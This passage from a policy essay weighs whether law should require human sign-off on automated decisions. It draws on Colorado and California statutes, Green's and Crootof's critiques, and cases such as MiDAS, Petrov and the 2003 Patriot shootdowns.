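If the test isn't met, she has the right to be notified beforehand and to opt out of the automated decision. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a person who must consider what she submits and can overturn the decision. She would send in her leave approval, and a reviewer who read it would almost certainly see the error. An appeal protects someone well if she has the missing fact and knows which fact is missing.

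As with Article 22, a business can avoid these duties by properly involving a person, but that person can still make a mistake. When SB 947 takes effect in July, it will apply alongside the privacy rules.

### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado avoids this difficulty because human review doesn't exempt a decision from its law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for organisations that check each output.

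The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes one rule that says a score or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the organisation reviews it before or while deciding. The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence, for example about what else the reviewer considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree.

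The Act also defines a reviewer in more detail than the other laws do. "Meaningful human review" means review by someone who has training, has authority to approve, change or override the decision, and doesn't default to the system's output. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

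A reviewer who met this definition would probably save the packer's job, because her leave approval is primary evidence and is available in the employer's own personnel system. But because the definition uses the word "available", the Act doesn't clearly require a reviewer to obtain a decisive document held by a former employer.

The weakness is that the packer can ask for a review only after an adverse outcome. By then she has lost her job, and the Act doesn't require her employer to keep paying her while she waits. The employer must tell her within 30 days of the decision what part the system played and how to use her rights. She can correct the hours in her record, but the Act doesn't require the employer to correct a score or prediction, which seems odd here because the score was based on the wrong hours. She would therefore need the review as well as the correction.

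Employers must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the Act leaves undefined. The adopted rules list factors including potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, whether it is technically feasible and whether qualified staff are available, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. Refusing the packer a review would be hard to defend, because losing a job is serious harm and checking a leave record takes a few minutes. A lender that rejects thousands of applicants a day would have a better argument that reviews cost too much.

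Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the August draft would have given organisations 45 days to complete a review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the draft would have barred reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to help them. The department revised the draft in October before adopting the rules, so an employer should check that both provisions are in the adopted text before relying on them.

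The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but may not be enforceable that day. Only the attorney general can bring a case under it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in federal court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The deadline for that motion is 17 December 2026, 28 days after the rules were adopted, and xAI might not file one. If enforcement begins, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

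### Public benefits and health insurance

The invented agency's claimant would get little help from these American laws. SB 947 covers employment, and California's privacy rules cover businesses. Colorado's Act does list public benefits, but the Department of Law stated in October that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. She would depend on older protections, such as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off someone's welfare payments. In the EU, the GDPR covers public agencies, and the AI Act lists eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use.

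California's Senate Bill 1120 is closer to what the claimant needs, although it concerns health insurance. An insurer may use software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its own conclusion solely on group data.

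The requirement to consider individual facts matters because a doctor can sign a denial without reviewing the patient's case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so denying care as medically unnecessary at that speed would break SB 1120's rule even if a licensed person made each decision. But the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to infer the breach from the insurer's records.

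Under California law, if an insurer can't decide in time because it lacks information it reasonably needs and has requested, it must tell the provider and the patient in writing what is missing. A similar rule for employers would have made the packer's manager ask about the missing 160 hours, if he had noticed they were missing. SB 1120 doesn't cover every patient, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

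## Whether human sign-off should be compulsory

The case for a law requiring a person to approve every high-stakes decision, even at an agency with no evidence that approval helps, depends on what the person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes lawmakers might have in mind. A person may correct errors, take over when a system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, show that something has been done, slow the process down, keep a job, or connect the system to its users. A reviewer who catches no errors could still do several of these. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say which they want, so nobody can tell whether the rule has worked.

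### Facts and overrides

The main argument for compulsory sign-off is that a person can find facts the system lacks. Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without sign-off. As Crootof and colleagues describe it, the agency's software, MiDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, MiDAS began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

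This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have been different to begin with. The reviewers' record was also poor, and at those rates they would still have approved 440 false accusations in every 1,000.

The best argument against compulsory sign-off is that when a system is more accurate than its reviewers, their overrides add errors. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a person in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis in which experienced radiologists were about 60% accurate and an AI system was 80% accurate. It reports that radiologists who work with such systems often do worse than the AI would alone, which fits the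 meta-analyses described earlier. Compulsory review could make this worse, because a person who is legally responsible for a decision may feel she has to contribute something.

But a system's average accuracy doesn't show how well it performs when a decisive fact is missing. Allegheny's hotline workers made good decisions despite many wrong scores, because they could check the county's records. The accuracy argument therefore supports compulsory sign-off where a decisive fact is likely to be missing and a person can get it. It counts against sign-off where the data are complete and the system is very accurate, however high the stakes.

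### Errors that repeat

A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time it runs. Suppose a computer rule and a group of caseworkers each get 500 out of 10,000 claims wrong. The caseworkers' mistakes may fall on all sorts of people, and someone who gets a bad decision this year may get a better one from a different caseworker next year. The rule's 500 mistakes may all affect seasonal workers, who will be refused every time they apply. If neighbouring agencies buy the same software, these workers will be refused there too.

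On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to repair. Once a programmer has corrected the rule, the agency can search its records for everyone affected, which it can't do for 500 separate lapses of attention. People can also make the same mistakes as each other. A prejudice may affect the same group in every office, and caseworkers who see "overpaid, 90%" may all defer to it.

Human inconsistency is an argument against sign-off. Two people with identical claims may get opposite results because different caseworkers read them, and neither may ever find out. A rule would treat them alike, but the rule itself may be unfair. A model trained on prejudiced decisions learns the prejudice and applies it more consistently than the original officials did. A reviewer might notice this, but she might also add a bias of her own, as judges in Virginia did.

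Noticing a repeated fault also takes far fewer reviews than catching every instance of it. The agency's missing employer reports cause 210 wrong flags. Suppose reviewers recognised the cause in only 2% of these, independently of one another. The chance that at least one reviewer would recognise it is

1 – 0.98²¹⁰ = 99%

The random check of 30 flags described earlier would probably reveal it too. The risk of repeated errors is therefore a good reason to have people examine some cases and report what caused the mistakes, but a much weaker reason to have them approve every case.

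### Who takes the blame

Supporters of sign-off also argue that someone must answer for a decision that harms a person. If a caseworker signs the demand, the claimant knows whom to ask about it, and officials cannot blame the computer. The caseworker also has a reason to check the demand carefully before signing.

A person who signs off risks taking the blame for an automated system over which she had limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several well-known accidents and described how this can happen. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that this also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

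One of their examples is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The notice showing which station was steering the ship was so small that two helmsmen misread the situation. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system for its destroyers.

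Similarly, police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false match by facial recognition software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline.

The best reply is that the law can hold the organisation responsible for every wrong decision, and the reviewer only for what she had the time, information and authority to check. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly recommends that the law take account of how each arrangement works and avoid scapegoating people for failures beyond their control. This would protect reviewers, but it also weakens the case for compulsory sign-off as a source of accountability, because an agency that has to compensate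 everyone it wrongly charges has a reason to check its demands whether or not a caseworker must sign them.

### A hearing before someone who understands

Some people object to automated decisions even when they are accurate. They argue that someone who may lose her income is owed a hearing by a person who can understand her explanation and be moved by it, and that an agency that denies her one fails to treat her as a person.

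Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, human involvement makes a decision more humane whatever the person does. In the weak form, the person matters because of what they do, such as listening to claimants' circumstances or letting claimants dispute the decision. Crootof and colleagues also cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate when AI was more involved, though the source of the data affected their views far more.

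The weak form is more convincing, but it doesn't show that sign-off should be compulsory. A caseworker can approve a demand from the file without speaking to the claimant, which leaves the claimant without a hearing. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is mainly about life choices such as careers, in which people are still working out what they want. Much of it therefore has little bearing on a benefit debt, but this criticism does apply. The woman who left her job in May would gain more from a caseworker asking her when she left than from a second signature on the demand.

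A law meant to protect dignity should therefore require the agency to contact the claimant before it acts, explain what it believes and consider her answer. A hearing held only on request would miss people who never see the agency's letter, as happened under Robodebt.

### The cost of waiting

Even a mediocre check may be worthwhile if a decision does permanent harm and waiting does almost none. Sending a repayment demand a week late, for example, does the agency very little harm. Human slowness also limits how many people a bad system can reach. Crootof and colleagues call this "friction". Australia's compliance officers investigated about 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, and at that rate, raising debts against several hundred thousand people would have taken at least five years.

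The delay caused by compulsory sign-off can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and a proper check takes half an hour. Five caseworkers, each spending 37.5 hours a week on these checks, would need almost 27 weeks. An eligible applicant could lose her home while waiting for someone to approve a decision in her favour. In a hospital, a sepsis warning that needs a busy doctor's approval may arrive too late.

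A sign-off rule should state what happens until the reviewer decides, because that affects who is harmed by the delay. If the agency keeps paying a claimant while it investigates, the agency bears most of the cost, but if it suspends her payments first, she does. Child protection has no safe default, because a child may come to harm at home and a needless separation may also do lasting harm.

If the agency has only enough caseworkers to trace the leaving dates on its 300 incomplete flags, a law that requires a review of all 600 would also take time away from the cases where review helps most. A compulsory rule might force the agency to hire more caseworkers, but if the rule sets no minimum time for a review, it can just as easily lead to 600 hurried approvals.

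### Green's case against oversight policies

Hurried approval lets errors through and can also make a bad system look safe. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen described earlier, makes this argument in the most detail. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents on American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them into three groups, each with its own weakness.

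| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token person |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | The term has no clear test, and the usual remedies don't reliably work |

Green first objects that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. He also doubts that training or explanations would solve the problem.

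His second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular, because the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, it raises the concerns about accuracy and fairness that worried the court.

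Organisations can also use a human reviewer for public relations. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that laws exempting systems with human involvement give organisations an incentive to claim human involvement without saying what the person does.

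### What Green would require instead

Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency justify a system before using it, in two stages.

First, the agency would explain in writing why the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithms became. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to combine the algorithm with human judgment, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve. Green suggests running the experiments with laypeople first, then with practitioners, and monitoring the results after launch.

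Second, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject the system. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

The proposal is right that an agency relying on a reviewer to make its system safe should have to show that she does. But Green's pessimism about reviewers rests heavily on research in which people couldn't look anything up. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception but doesn't consider how much access to the original records might explain it. His first round of tests would have the same limitation, because a layperson in an online experiment can't ring an employer. An agency could therefore reject a form of review that would be useful when reviewers can make such checks.

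Green also says that if an algorithm ignores a relevant factor, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. But the agency can add a factor only if it has the information, and it can't add a leaving date that the employer never reported. Abandoning the model would also end its use on complete records. Green's scheme gives a better answer if the agency applies it to each kind of record separately. Whether a claimant earned wages is a factual question that needs little discretion, and for such questions Green would rely mainly on the algorithm if it is trustworthy and mainly on people if it isn't. The agency's model is trustworthy only on complete records, so under Green's scheme the agency would rely mainly on people for incomplete ones.

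Institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. Officials misled the Australian Cabinet process about Robodebt, and similar officials could write a misleading justification under Green's system. Public review would help only if outsiders had the data and skill to test the agency's claims. A slow approval process could also prolong human decisions that are worse than the algorithm's. Green rightly replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms, but it may not make them.

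Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's criticism but are neutral on whether people or algorithms should decide. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weakness without considering how the two will affect each other. For instance, many American states require doctors to consult an opioid misuse risk score. The company that produces the score insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who prescribes against a high score risks prosecution.

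They would regulate the whole arrangement, including the screen, training, workload and management, much as regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors. They criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it did not require organisations using a system to train the overseer or give her authority. The final Act requires both, so lawmakers can improve a sign-off rule without giving up on human review.

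### A Soviet missile warning

The best-known argument for keeping a person involved is the story of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The centre's satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

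Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. His situation was close to ideal for a reviewer, because he had a second source, a few minutes to think, and an understanding of nuclear strategy that the satellite system lacked. He also had reason to hesitate, since passing on a false warning might have helped start a nuclear war.

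But one success isn't enough to establish a success rate. The Wilson interval, used earlier for planted errors, runs from 21% to 100% for one success in one attempt. Even that is too generous, because it assumes the case was chosen at random. People remember Petrov because he was right, and if an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack, there might be nobody left to study the case.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain and that the odds were about even. He said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Compulsory sign-off would have ensured that an officer judged the warning, but that officer might not have been Petrov.

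### Allied aircraft over Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

People approved the shot at the Tornado. According to the British inquiry's 2004 report, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The aircraft didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had covered little about identifying false alarms.

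The F/A-18 case was different. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be ready, but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, which made her only a switch in Baum and Laux's terms, though she thought she was a gate.

A warning was also more likely to be false than the crews may have realised. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. The board also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the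 Army had trained crews to trust the software.

Compulsory sign-off would not have saved the Tornado, because the missile crew did sign off. They had a minute to decide, one misleading screen, and good reason to think that waiting could kill them. A working link to other units might have helped. So might a rule against firing at an unconfirmed track, though it would have exposed crews to real missiles. A true approval requirement might have made a difference for the F/A-18, because the commander hadn't decided to fire.

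### Alternatives to compulsory sign-off

Instead of requiring a person to sign off on every decision, a government that wants to protect people from a system's mistakes can ban the system, give people a right of appeal, have someone audit a sample of decisions, or let favourable decisions take effect automatically and require a person to approve adverse ones.

Suppose the invented agency's 600 flags came from 6,000 claims, and the model cleared the other 5,400. The table compares what happens to the 600 flagged claims, based on these assumptions:

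- A caseworker who makes enquiries catches 90% of the wrong flags, and one who only reads the file catches 20%. Both reject 10% of the right flags.
- One in ten of the people wrongly charged appeals and wins. Nobody else appeals.
- The audit checks 30 flags before any demand goes out, discovers the problem with missing reports, and leads the agency to drop every incomplete flag.

| Rule | Reviews | Wrongful debts | Missed overpayments |
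|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on all claims, with enquiries | 6,000 | 24 | 36 |
| Sign-off on all claims, file only | 6,000 | 192 | 36 |
| Ban on the model | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| Right of appeal | 24 | 216 | 0 |
| Audit by sample | 30 | About 30 | About 90 |
| Sign-off on adverse decisions only, with enquiries | 600 | 24 | 36 |

A ban prevents every wrongful debt that the model would cause. It makes sense where even an accurate system would be unjust, or where nobody can make the system accurate enough. But the agency would also lose 270 correct flags on complete records. Investigators might find some of those overpayments in other ways, but they would also make mistakes.

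The right of appeal is cheap and lets the claimant produce her payslip, but it leaves 216 wrongful debts in place. Green adds that appealing puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. An appeal works better as a backup to another safeguard than on its own.

The audit does well for only 30 reviews, but it depends on someone working out why the flags are wrong and on the database showing which records are incomplete. If the agency audited only after sending the demands, all 240 wrongful debts would already exist. An audit may also miss a problem that affects only a few people, such as a payroll error at one small employer.

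Reviewing only adverse decisions protects flagged claimants as well as reviewing every decision, with a tenth of the work, and it avoids making eligible people wait for approval. But it can be hard to tell which decisions are adverse. Closing a child-protection report is favourable to the parents but may leave the child in danger. A clear mammogram may be wrong, and a benefit paid by mistake may become a debt a year later. Where a decision affects more than one person, or a mistake in someone's favour can later hurt them, the agency should also check a random sample of favourable decisions.

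For benefits, the strongest case is for compulsory sign-off on adverse decisions that are hard to undo, combined with audits and a right of appeal. The main advantage of compulsion over leaving the choice to the agency is that an agency often doesn't know where its data are incomplete and may save money by not finding out. But the rule should let the agency stop reviewing decisions based on complete records if it shows on verified cases that review doesn't improve them, as Green's burden of proof would require. Caseworkers would then have more time for the other decisions. If a caseworker can't get the deciding fact, her signature shouldn't be enough to let the demand go out.
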